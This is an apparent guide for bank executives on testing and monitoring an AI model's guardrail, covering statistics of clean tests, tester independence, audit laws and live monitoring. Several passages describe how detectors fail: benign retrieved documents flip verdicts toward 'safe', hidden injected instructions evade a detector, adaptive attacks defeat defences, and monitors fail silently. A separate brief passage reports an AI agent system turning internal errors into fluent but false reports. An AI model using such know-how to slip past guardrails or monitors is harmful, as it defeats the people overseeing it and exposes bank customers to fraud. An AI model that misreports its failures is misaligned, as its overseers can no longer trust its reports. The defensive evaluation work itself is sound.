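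Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a series of tests with no misses shows about a guardrail's miss rate, using a statistical rule she credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a guardrail misses 1% of attempts, its chance of stopping any one attempt is 0.99, and its chance of stopping 299 independent attempts in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A reviewer who sees no misses in 299 independent tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%.

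If a guardrail has no misses in n independent tests, the result supports a miss rate below approximately 3/n. For example, 300 tests with no misses support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. The same approximation works for wrong blocks.

It also exposes weak claims. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on how to test AI systems without overclaiming, found no false alarms in 20 trials and reported an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-alarm rate. Chen is less careful in reporting a false-positive rate of "0.00%" for one version of his guardrail, based on 48 legitimate questions. No errors in 48 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. At the bank, a 6% rate would mean 60,000 wrongly blocked requests a day.

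The bank claims a catch rate of at least 95% in each of three categories. Testing each category 59 times with no misses would be enough to support that claim. But a guardrail that missed only 2% of attempts would pass such a test only about three times in ten. A test of 208 attempts with up to five misses allowed would support the claim equally well, and the same guardrail would pass it about three times in four. The bank has to set the number of tests and the number of misses allowed before testing begins, as it does with its minimum catch rate.

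A single failure in a large test can be evidence that a guardrail's failure rate is low. Kaur calculates that one failure in 520 attempts favors a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, since a 1% rate would have produced about five failures. But a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the guardrail can fail in that way, however many other tests it passes.

The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 300, since a detector that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. Repeating the same request doesn't add independent tests either, but it shows whether the result is consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared a model's replies to each harmful prompt across 20 runs with different random settings. A single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised agreement to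 95%. The model was small and is now old, and the paper examined the model's refusals, not a guardrail's decisions. But many detectors are small language models, so a buyer should ask whether the supplier ran each test more than once.

Finally, the rule covers only attempts like the ones tested. A fixed list of attempts cannot reproduce a fraudster who changes his approach after every refusal, so testing for that requires a different method.

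Clean tests provide little evidence about very rare failures. If a reviewer thinks failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, 520 clean tests would, by Kaur's figures, reduce the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. Even 100,000 clean tests could not halve the odds of the worse rate once the rates being compared fall below about 1.4 in 100,000. The bank should not rely on a clean test report to rule out a catastrophe such as thousands of transfers at once. A hard limit on how much money the assistant can send in an hour would give better protection, and an engineer can inspect it directly.

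### How a test set misleads

Most published error rates come from sets of requests assembled for testing. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank about what such a set can show in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*. Their guardrail looked for fixed patterns, such as card numbers, in draft emails. On 29 labelled drafts, it caught 11 of 16 violations (a catch rate of 68.8%) and blocked 4 of 13 clean drafts (a false-positive rate of 30.8%). Its precision was 73.3%. With so few cases, the true catch rate on similar drafts could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%.

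The team had also written many of the drafts specifically to defeat the guardrail, so Grynets and colleagues say the figures show how it fails, not how often it would fail in ordinary use. All the misses involved wording or formatting that the patterns did not cover, and all the wrong blocks involved harmless numbers that looked like sensitive ones. This helps an engineer repair the guardrail, but it would be a mistake to multiply the 30.8% by the bank's traffic and report that 308,000 customers a day will be turned away.

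*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes adjusting test results to match real traffic by weighting the result for each kind of case by how often that kind occurs in use. Suppose that the bank tests 150 attempts to see other people's accounts and 150 unauthorised transfers, and that the guardrail stops 98% of the account attempts and 80% of the transfers. The plain average is 89%. If nine out of ten real violations are account attempts, the weighted average is 96.2%, which is a better estimate of the overall catch rate. But it hides the weak result on transfers, which is why the bank's claim sets 95% for each category separately. The weights are also based on last month's fraud, so they will become outdated if fraudsters discover that transfers work and attempt more of them.

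Some errors come from testing for the wrong kind of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used detector from Meta, on two sets. It flagged 85% of violations in a set the researchers compiled, but only 54% of malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The false-positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. Meta trained the detector to recognise harmful content, and an instruction to send money to a new account contains nothing offensive. The bank's claim covers instructions hidden in documents, so a good score on offensive content would not support that part of the claim.

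Detection rates can also vary by language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran the same detector on requests to write misinformation in many languages. The detector flagged fewer than 10% of requests in Igbo, a major Nigerian language, but often above 30% to 50% in other languages. A bank whose customers write in several languages needs separate results for each, because a combined average would mostly reflect performance in English.

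### When documents change the verdict

Many assistants look up documents before they answer. The bank's assistant might retrieve the terms and conditions, and the guardrail may then see those pages alongside the customer's message. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless documents affect a detector's verdict. They gave five detectors 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not make any request less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

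For checks on incoming requests, the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the detector. On average, 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For checks on replies, the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases, ranging from 5% to 15%. The researchers examined 150 of those changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse. One passage caused most of the effect, and adding more made only a modest difference.

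When She and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless requests, most of the changed results in the incoming checks were corrections, with detectors now allowing requests they had wrongly blocked. Ordinary, informative text seems to push a detector towards "safe", whatever the request. A bank that connected its assistant to a document library might therefore see fewer complaints about wrong blocks and conclude that the guardrail had improved, even though more violations were getting through.

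Simple fixes helped little. Telling the detectors to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts, but for four of the five request checks, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse. Letting one detector reason for longer reduced the changes by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The study covers five detectors and one collection of documents, so the bank's guardrail may do better. The bank should test it on the same inputs it will receive in use, including the documents.

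### Honest questions with alarming words

Chen's test set contains 238 legitimate legal questions that mention crimes, banned substances or extremism. A typical question asks whether an act is an offence under a particular article of the criminal law. A detector not adapted to such questions blocked 85 of them (35.7%), and another blocked 215. After Chen trained the first detector on similar material, it blocked one question.

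That is an impressive repair, though Chen was testing his own system and has no co-authors. The retraining also lowered the detector's accuracy on a general safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, and accuracy recovered only when he mixed general examples back into the training. A supplier who fixes one kind of false positive should therefore rerun all the other tests.

At the bank, the equivalent is a customer who writes, "Someone has got into my mother's account and is sending money out. What do I do?" Her message uses many of the same words as an attack. If 5,000 of the day's requests were like this and the guardrail blocked 35.7% of them, it would turn away nearly 1,800 worried people. These blocks would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so the bank could still meet its 1% target. The test set should include a separate group of such messages, with its own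 maximum false-positive rate.

### Checking the AI judge

Scoring a guardrail test requires deciding whether each request was a violation and whether the guardrail handled it properly. Companies that run thousands of tests often use another language model, known as an AI judge, to make these decisions. The judge is also a detector, so its mistakes cause errors in the test results.

If the guardrail misses 15 of 300 violations, its miss rate is 5%. A judge that overlooks four in ten of those misses reports only nine, so the miss rate appears to be 3%. If the same judge found no misses in 300 tests, the result would support a miss rate below about 1.7%, rather than the 1% it would support with a perfect judge. If the judge and the guardrail use similar models, the judge may well tend to overlook the same violations that the guardrail missed.

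Automatic labelling can be much more accurate for some categories than for others within one project. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a classifier to sort reports of AI security incidents into categories from a well-known industry list of risks, then compared its labels with labels assigned without sight of the classifier's answers. In the best category, 93% of the incidents the classifier put there were correctly placed, compared with 13% in the worst, a difference that an average across the categories would have hidden.

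The bank can do the same by having people who know its policy label a random sample of the test cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. It should then compare their labels with the verdicts for each category, and separately for cases that the judge marked as caught and as missed. NVIDIA recommends checking a sample by hand for each policy, running the judge several times, and having a person review any case where its verdicts conflict.

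Human labels are not perfect either. Two people independently labelled every item in Chen's set, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The two labellers' agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Low agreement often means that the policy is unclear, which a better judge will not fix. For example, Pal and colleagues' mixed messages each combine an ordinary request with a forbidden one, and people have to decide how the policy treats such messages before a better judge can help.

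To find out whether an unauthorised test payment went through, the bank can check the ledger instead of asking a human or AI judge. Grynets and colleagues rank such direct checks of what happened above both human and AI opinions, and they do not accept an AI judge's score as independent proof or as grounds for launch.

### What suppliers and researchers rarely report

Even careful error rates omit much of what a buyer needs to make a launch decision. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 sources on the use of language models for fraud detection, content moderation and related work. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigations clearly reported how long each decision took, what it cost, or whether the scores were calibrated. Most of the 18 reported performance on a stored set of cases, and only three included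 evidence from reviewers or users.

Research on content moderation reported on efficiency or running costs somewhat more often, in four of 14 sources. Part of the difference may come from the search, because Gabani looked specifically for moderation systems in live use but made no equally targeted search for running costs in fraud detection. He also classified the sources without a second person to check his decisions. Companies also have a good reason to keep some of this information private, since fraudsters would read it.

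The gap matters to the bank because a guardrail can pass every accuracy test and still be unusable. A check that costs a tenth of a penny comes to £365,000 a year at a million requests a day. The bank also cannot use the threshold formula without calibration.

Gabani proposes a minimum list of evidence: how fast the system has to be, the cost per decision, the threshold and what happens on each side of it, whether the system's explanations match the evidence, and how it behaves under attack. Explanations matter wherever staff review the system's blocks, because a plausible but false reason could persuade them to uphold a wrong block. Gabani would treat a system without most of this evidence as a prototype. A supplier that won't publish its figures can show them to the bank's reviewer in confidence, and the bank can measure speed and cost itself in a trial.

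## Who should test the guardrail, and how independent must they be?

Whoever tests a guardrail usually has something to gain from the result. The supplier wants to sell it, and the bank's head of digital services wants to launch the assistant. Even honest people who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. A reviewer should therefore consider who ran each test as well as the score.

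The bank claims that its guardrail stops at least 95% of attempts in each category. Here are the five usual sources of evidence for such a claim, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Who gains from a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside tester chosen by the buyer** | Failures that nobody at the bank thought of | Weaknesses that take longer to find than the bank has paid for | The bank, and a tester who hopes for repeat work |
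| **Separate internal team** | Gaps between the bank's policy and what the guardrail does | Attacks the bank has never met | The bank, which employs the team |
| **Team that built the system** | Faulty settings and broken updates, often within hours | Its own wrong assumptions | The team, which wants to launch |
| **Supplier** | How the detector performs on a general test set | The bank's customers, policy and settings | The supplier |
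| **Public reward programme** | Bypasses that no employee or contractor tried | Anything that nobody reports | The bank; participants earn money only from bad results |

The supplier's figures are useful mainly for ruling products out. If a supplier's best result is below the bank's minimum, the bank can reject the product, since the supplier had every reason to show a better one. The building team's tests are weak evidence for a launch decision, but only that team can test every small change on the day it happens. Builders can also be candid, as Grynets and colleagues were about their own guardrail's failures.

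An outside tester ranks first partly because it can examine risks the bank would rather avoid. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine. A bank that hires an outsider but dictates every test loses much of that benefit. The Institute also thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. Methods have improved since it wrote this, before February 2025, but Kaur's calculations still show that no practical number of tests without a failure can rule out a very rare one.

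A reward programme pays members of the public who report a bypass that the bank can reproduce. It may be the quickest way to learn that a claim is false, but it ranks last because it can't support a catch rate. The bank doesn't know how many attempts were made, so three reports in a month might follow 30 attempts or 30,000. No reports might mean that the guardrail is strong, or that the reward is too small to attract skilled testers. A fraudster who can empty accounts will probably earn more by doing so than by reporting the bypass. The bank would also need to supply dummy accounts, since it can't invite strangers to attack real ones. Because the bank decides which reports count, it could keep its record clean by rejecting them, so the reviewer should see the rejected reports too.

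### Testing that responds to the guardrail

A fixed test list is a set of attempts that someone wrote in advance. The bank can run the same list after every change and compare the scores to spot a broken update. But the list becomes less useful as people discover new bypasses and engineers who see which items failed repair the guardrail for those items. After a few rounds, a rising score may show only that the team has fitted the guardrail to the list. The bank can slow this by hiding part of the list from the people who adjust the detector.

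In adaptive testing, the testers see the result of each attempt and adjust the next one, as a real fraudster would. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that published defences with low failure rates on fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time under adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so 50% is not an estimate of how often these defences would fail in ordinary use. The result is still a good reason not to choose a guardrail on its fixed-test score alone.

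The rule for tests with no misses doesn't apply to adaptive tests, because it assumes independent attempts and each adaptive attempt builds on the last. If a tester fails 299 times and succeeds on the 300th, the miss rate is not one in 300, because the tester now knows a bypass that may work nearly every time. The bank therefore needs fixed tests to estimate its catch rate on known kinds of attempt, and adaptive tests to learn how much effort a new bypass takes.

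The AI Security Institute estimates from its work on frontier models that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Tests with some expert effort take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. A worrying result leads to the next, deeper level of testing. The bank could similarly run automated tests after each change and bring in experts before launch, or when the assistant gains a new power such as making payments.

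The bank can give experts a script, such as the steps of a known type of fraud, or a goal, such as getting £500 out of an account that isn't theirs. A goal is more likely to lead them to something the bank hadn't imagined. But the Institute warns that expert testing covers fewer areas than automated testing and usually tries each scenario only once, so the bank should ask testers to repeat any attack that succeeds.

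### How independent is independent enough?

In 2026, California and Illinois wrote conditions for independence into laws on AI audits. Neither law covers an ordinary bank's guardrail test, but the bank can apply the same conditions.

The California law *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids auditors to assess a control they materially designed, built or operated. An audit firm can't assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility in that job for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors also can't look for a job with the client during the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

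Both laws still let a company pay its own auditor. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. The bank can reduce the problem by having its reviewer, rather than the head of digital services, hire the outside tester and receive the full report first. It can also change testers every few years, though it must then teach each new one how the system works.

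A government tester is not automatically independent either. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Anyone relying on a tester should check who it answers to now as well as who it answered to when it was set up.

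The bank's testers should be more independent where a miss would cost more. The development team can test a change to the wording of a refusal, and the separate internal team can check the result. The bank estimates that a miss by the guardrail's check on payments would cost £5,000, so an outside tester should examine the system before launch and after any major change. A small company whose assistant only answers questions about opening hours could reasonably do without an outside tester.

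### What a test report must contain

"We tested the guardrail extensively and found no serious issues" tells the bank's reviewer almost nothing. A useful report would look more like this invented one:

> Two testers spent 60 hours each, between 8 and 19 February, testing the customer assistant on the bank's website, with the model, detector, threshold and policy wording in place on 8 February (version numbers attached). They had test accounts holding dummy money, the written policy, and the guardrail's decision on each attempt, but they did not see the detector's scores or code. They made 416 attempts to send money without authorisation, and 3 succeeded, the first after 22 hours. They also made 390 attempts to see another person's account, of which 1 succeeded, and 210 attempts to obtain credentials, none of which succeeded. The four successes came from two weaknesses, and each successful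 attempt worked again in at least 6 of 10 repeats. The test did not cover the mobile app, stolen logins, or instructions hidden in documents.

The testers found two weaknesses, and anyone who learns of them can get through the guardrail more than half the time. The supplier could still truthfully summarise this report as "the guardrail stopped 99.6% of 1,016 expert attacks". The number of hours matters more here than the percentage, because it is a rough guide to how long a determined fraudster would have to work.

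The last line of the report also shows that the testers didn't examine the mobile app, fraudsters with stolen logins or instructions hidden in documents, all of which the bank's claim covers. The reviewer can't count this report as evidence for those parts of the claim, however good the other results are.

The meaning of a test result depends on how much access the testers had. If testers who know the policy and can see every decision cannot get past the guardrail, that is better evidence than the failure of testers who had only a chat window. If they do get past it, a fraudster without their knowledge might need longer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators use some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. What each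 evaluator sees depends on its task. A bank's supplier will rarely offer this much access, but the test report should state what the supplier did offer.

California's law requires audit reports to identify anything within the scope that the auditors did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available to them. Illinois requires the report to name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method. The bank could ask a tester it hires privately for all of this information.

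### What a certificate establishes

Suppliers often answer a request for test results with a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. This certificate shows that an assessor found that the company's management system met the standard, which covers responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. A company could earn one with a guardrail that catches only half of all violations, if it had measured the problem and was managing it.

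A SOC 2 report may confirm that a guardrail in the company's system description ran throughout the period the report covers. But a guardrail can check every message and still catch very little of what it should, so the report alone doesn't give the bank a catch rate.

AIUC-1, a newer private standard for AI agents, comes closer because its tests include attacks on the agent itself. The details here come from three firms that earn money from the standard. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for certification help, auditors review a company's controls every year, and technical testing happens at least every three months. Schellman, which audits companies against the standard, says the tests cover data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the agent reads). Sensiba, another audit firm, says an agent faces thousands of hostile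 prompts before it can be certified, and that an auditor also reviews the live system's code, configuration and logs.

These tests examine the whole agent rather than the guardrail alone. Most of a good result may come from the model's own refusals, as in NVIDIA's chatbot test, and those refusals could change when the supplier replaces the model.

The arrangement's independence also has weak points. According to Schellman, AIUC, the company behind the standard, first helps an applicant close gaps in its policies and technical set-up, then runs the technical tests. Schellman carries out the final audit and does no consulting, which helps. But AIUC accredits the auditors, and the applicant chooses both its auditor and which agent to submit. A bank looking at an AIUC-1 certificate should check that it covers the agent the bank is buying, with the same tools. It should then ask for the underlying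 report to see how many attempts the testers made in each category, how many succeeded, and whether the testers adapted their attempts to the guardrail.

Quarterly testing is slow for a bank, even though it is frequent for a certification. If a complete bypass appeared the day after a test, about 9,000 violations could get through before the next test.

### The new audit rules and whom they bind

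An executive may still have to decide who tests the guardrail, because the rules on compulsory AI audits that arrived in 2026 mostly concern other companies and other risks.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Developers of the largest AI models with annual revenue above $500 million | A yearly independent audit of how they manage catastrophic risk | From 1 January 2028 |
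| **California AB 1405** | Anyone selling audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law | Registration, independence and a report that states its limits | From 1 January 2029 |
| **White House accord** | The six companies that signed it, voluntarily | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | External auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide. The law applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which excludes the bank and nearly every other business that uses AI. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements, which include publishing and obeying a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly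 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so an emptied current account would not qualify.

The audit could still help the bank indirectly. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so from 2028 the bank may be able to read an outside assessment of how the developer of its model runs its internal controls. The redactions could remove much of the useful detail, and DLA Piper notes that even the state has no explicit right to an unredacted copy. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

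California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require anyone to be audited. It covers audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test that the bank commissions for its own reasons would probably fall outside it. The state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Under the law's text on CalMatters, the register will carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registration gives a buyer a way to identify an auditor and complain about it, but does not prove the auditor's skill. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

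*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories of the 29 September 2026 White House accord as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. Two auditors could therefore examine two companies in different ways and both report that the controls work.

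At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor who started before those standards existed would have had to decide what to audit against. To avoid this problem, the bank should write its claim before it hires a tester.

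The accord's structure is still worth copying. One group runs the controls, another checks them, an outsider checks both, and a committee of independent directors hears from all three and makes sure the faults get fixed. The bank already has an owner and a reviewer, so it would only need to add the outsider and the committee.

### What the buyer needs in the contract

None of these rules gives the bank a right to test a guardrail it buys, or to know when the supplier changes it. The bank has to get those rights in the contract, before it signs and while the supplier still wants the sale. It should ask for these terms:

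- The bank, and any outside tester it chooses, may try to defeat the guardrail in the bank's own configuration. Standard terms of use may forbid such attempts, and a supplier that mistook the testers for criminals could suspend the bank's account during the test. The bank needs the same permission from the companies that supply its model and host its system.
- The supplier will give 30 days' notice of any change to the detector, its default settings or the model underneath it, and will let the bank keep the old version until it has retested. Urgent security repairs can go in at once, with notice the same day. Without this term, the bank's claim that its detector is unchanged since February could become false without anyone at the bank knowing.
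- The bank can export a log of every decision, with the time, the score, the action taken, and the versions of the detector and policy. The contract should also state who may read the logs and how long the supplier keeps them, because they will contain customers' private messages.
- The supplier will hand over the full test report behind any certificate or advertised catch rate, including the failures and the limits on scope.
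- The supplier will tell the bank promptly when it learns of a bypass that works against the product, whoever found it.

Suppliers may object that testers and logs would expose trade secrets. The Illinois General Assembly dealt with a similar objection by giving auditors all the material they reasonably need, while letting developers require confidentiality, limit note-taking and keep the documents on their own premises. A guardrail supplier could give the bank's tester access on the same terms.

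A small company may be unable to change a large supplier's standard terms, but it can still log each guardrail decision in its own software, rerun a fixed test regularly to catch unannounced changes, and compare suppliers on how much testing they allow. If a supplier forbids all testing, the buyer cannot verify the claimed catch rate, so it should limit what the assistant can do.

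## How can leaders tell that the guardrail still works after launch?

Test results from February may not show how well the guardrail works in June. By then, fraudsters will have tried new approaches, customers will be asking about different things, and the supplier may have changed the detector. The bank therefore needs evidence from live use, but the practice for collecting it is less settled than a leader might expect.

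*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys what makes such monitoring difficult. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with federal agencies, AI developers, companies that use AI, outside testers and academics. The document gives total attendance as more than 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

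The NIST AI 800-4 survey records what practitioners find hard and does not test any monitoring method. Its main finding is that best practice, validated methods and even shared terms are still immature. It also sets no requirements, so a supplier's claim that a dashboard "meets NIST AI 800-4" is meaningless.

Its six categories of monitoring are still a useful checklist. For the bank's guardrail, they might cover the following:

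| NIST category | What the bank would monitor |
|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Misses and wrong blocks |
| **Operational** | Speed, outages and requests that went unchecked |
| **Human factors** | Whether customers understand a block and can reach a member of staff |
| **Security** | New bypasses, and how much effort they take |
| **Compliance** | Whether the policy and the logs still follow the law |
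| **Large-scale impacts** | Whether the assistant shuts some groups of customers out |

Whether a guardrail still works is mostly a question of functionality, although people tend to think of guardrails as security measures. A bank that left the monitoring to its security team might track attacks closely and never notice the customers it was turning away. Some of the most basic obstacles that Rao and colleagues report also concern functionality. Live requests arrive without correct answers attached, gradual changes are hard to detect, and there is no agreed threshold for acting on worse results.

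### Why the number of blocks proves nothing

The number of requests the guardrail blocks is the easiest figure to report. On an ordinary day at the bank, it is 10,094. The table shows how it would change on some unusual days.

| What happened | Blocks that day | Misses that day |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing unusual** | 10,094 | 5 |
| **Traffic rose by 5%** | 10,599 | 5 |
| **Fraudsters made twice as many attempts** | 10,189 | 10 |
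| **A new bypass defeated the guardrail completely** | 9,999 | 100 |
| **Clearer policy wording halved the wrong blocks** | 5,095 | 5 |
| **A higher threshold halved the wrong blocks and cut the catch rate to 85%** | 5,085 | 15 |

A complete failure lowers the count by less than 1%, which nobody would notice on a busy Monday. The number of blocks is almost the same on the last two days, even though the bank improved its guardrail on one of them and misses tripled on the other.

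Pal and colleagues make the same point about Uber's guardrail. They track how often it allows and blocks requests, and how often a new version of the policy disagrees with the current one, but they use these figures only to find examples worth investigating. Measuring an error rate requires examples whose correct answer is already known, or live samples that somebody has judged independently. At Uber, a stronger AI model judges live samples without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then judge the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, because two models can make the same mistake.

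The size of such samples affects how reliable an error rate is. Supporting Uber's reported live miss rate of under 2% would take about 150 independently judged violations with no misses, and more if any were missed.

Wrong blocks are much easier to measure than misses. If the bank's staff review 200 randomly chosen blocks a week, they will find that about 198 were legitimate requests. Multiplying that share by the total number of blocks gives an estimate of how many legitimate requests were blocked, and dividing that estimate by the number of all legitimate requests gives the false-positive rate.

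### Looking for misses among the requests that passed

To find misses, staff have to review requests that the guardrail let through. On an ordinary day, 5 of the bank's 989,906 passed requests are misses, so staff who reviewed a random sample of 1,000 every day would find one miss about every 200 days, on average. That is longer than the six months that the bank's claim covers. Even if the guardrail stopped catching anything, they would need ten days, on average, to find the first miss.

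Reviewing the requests most likely to be misses is more efficient. Suppose that 1% of the passed requests, about 9,900 a day, scored just below the threshold, and that 4 of the 5 misses are among them. Reviewing 1,000 of these a day would find about 0.4 misses a day, or one every two and a half days. That is 80 times as many as a random sample of the same size would find. At two minutes a request, either review takes four or five people.

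To estimate the total, the bank can then weight each miss by the number of requests it represents. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of 9,900 requests, or about one in ten, 12 misses found in a month suggest about 120 in that group.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure what share of the content people viewed broke the rules. The system favours widely seen and risky-looking items when it draws the sample, then corrects for that choice in the estimate. Every item has some chance of selection, including those without a risk score. Since the score only influences which items get reviewed, Pinterest can compare estimates from before and after a change to its blocking threshold.

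This approach depends on how well the score predicts errors. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested ways of choosing which cases to check. Its method sorts cases into groups and then favours the riskier ones within each group. In an image-recognition test with an error rate of about 1%, 100 cases chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as about 900 chosen at random. In a breast cancer data set, choosing by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, because the score was a poor guide to the errors. Adding the groups made the method better than random. The rarest errors in the tests occurred in 0.44% of cases, hundreds of times the rate of misses in the bank's passed traffic.

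A new bypass may well make a request look innocent, so that it scores nowhere near the threshold. The bank should therefore also review some requests from the other 99%. But if staff review 200 of those a day for a month and find nothing, that is still consistent with nearly 500 misses a day, a hundred times as many as the bank believes it has. Staff cannot practically review enough requests to confirm that so large a group contains almost no violations.

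Pinterest uses an AI model to label its samples, which Dobi and colleagues say is about 15 times faster than relying on people alone and costs less than a tenth as much. Labelling errors, like wrong blocks, matter more as violations become rarer. At the bank, a labeller that wrongly flagged one innocent request in 1,000 would report about one false miss and 0.4 real ones a day from the 1,000 requests near the threshold. A person should confirm each miss the labeller flags before it goes into a report.

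### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a known violation that the bank inserts into the live system to see whether the guardrail stops it. The bank knows the right answer in advance, so it doesn't have to search a million requests for five misses.

The bank might send 20 seeded violations a day in each of its three categories, using dummy accounts with dummy money. At a catch rate of 95%, about one in 20 will get through. The bank could investigate a category if 5 or more of a day's 20 get through, or 14 or more of a week's 140. Across the three categories, each of these triggers would go off by chance about once in six months. If the catch rate in one category fell to 50%, the daily trigger would almost certainly go off the same day. At 80%, it would take two or three days. At 90%, the weekly trigger would usually go off first.

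The bank also needs to know quickly if somebody has switched the guardrail off. Every five minutes, it can send a blatant violation that the guardrail has always stopped, so even one miss is a reason to call an engineer.

Several details determine whether these tests mean anything:

- The tests should enter through the website and the mobile app, as a customer's message would. Sending them straight to the detector would not reveal that a new version of the app had stopped using it.
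- The log should show that the guardrail blocked the request. If the model refused it instead, the customer-facing result looks the same and the guardrail may be off.
- Some seeded requests should be legitimate, such as the message from a customer who has found a stranger in her mother's account. These test for wrong blocks.
- As with the fixed test list, the people who adjust the detector should not see the whole set. The bank should also keep adding new kinds of attempt, because a seeded test says nothing about a type of fraud that nobody has thought to seed.

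### When the monitor reports nothing

A monitor that raises no alarms may have nothing to find, or it may not work. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to tell which. Wu runs a system of AI agents that writes regular digests and analyses. He had found that about 70% of its silent failures were noticed only when a person read the output as a user would, while thousands of automated tests reported no problem. He therefore built an automated observer to look for one dangerous kind of failure, in which the system turns an internal error into a fluent but false report.

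Before reading the results, Wu wrote down when he would let the observer raise real alarms and how he would judge them. The observer then ran for 12 recorded days and raised none, so its precision was zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Under his own rules, Wu could not present the lack of false alarms as a success. By 5 October 2026, another 56 daily records had passed without an alarm.

Tests on stored examples suggest why the absence of alerts is hard to interpret. The observer caught all six known failures it was built to catch and wrongly flagged none of four sound reports, but it missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Wu checked each detection rule by disabling it and confirming that the failure it was meant to catch then got through. The bank can do the same in a test copy of its system by switching off the guardrail and checking that the seeded violations succeed.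 If they still fail, something else is stopping them, and the seeded tests are not measuring the guardrail.

The observer also had ten silent failures. For example, the setting meant to turn on its alarms was never connected, so switching it on would have changed nothing. Wu later found similar faults elsewhere in the system. One check reported that an audit log was intact after the whole log had been deleted, and a security scan gave the same reassuring message whether it had found no leaks or had failed to run.

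Wu's evidence comes from one system, which he built and judged himself with help from an AI model, so it can't show how common these faults are. But looking for them takes little effort, so somebody at the bank should ask what each line on a dashboard would display if the monitor behind it had stopped.

### Complaints, and failures that nobody complains about

Customer reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, which no sampling plan or seeded test can do. But they are much less useful for counting failures. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that user reports were only weakly related to how much forbidden content people saw. Some users went looking for that content and so do not report it.

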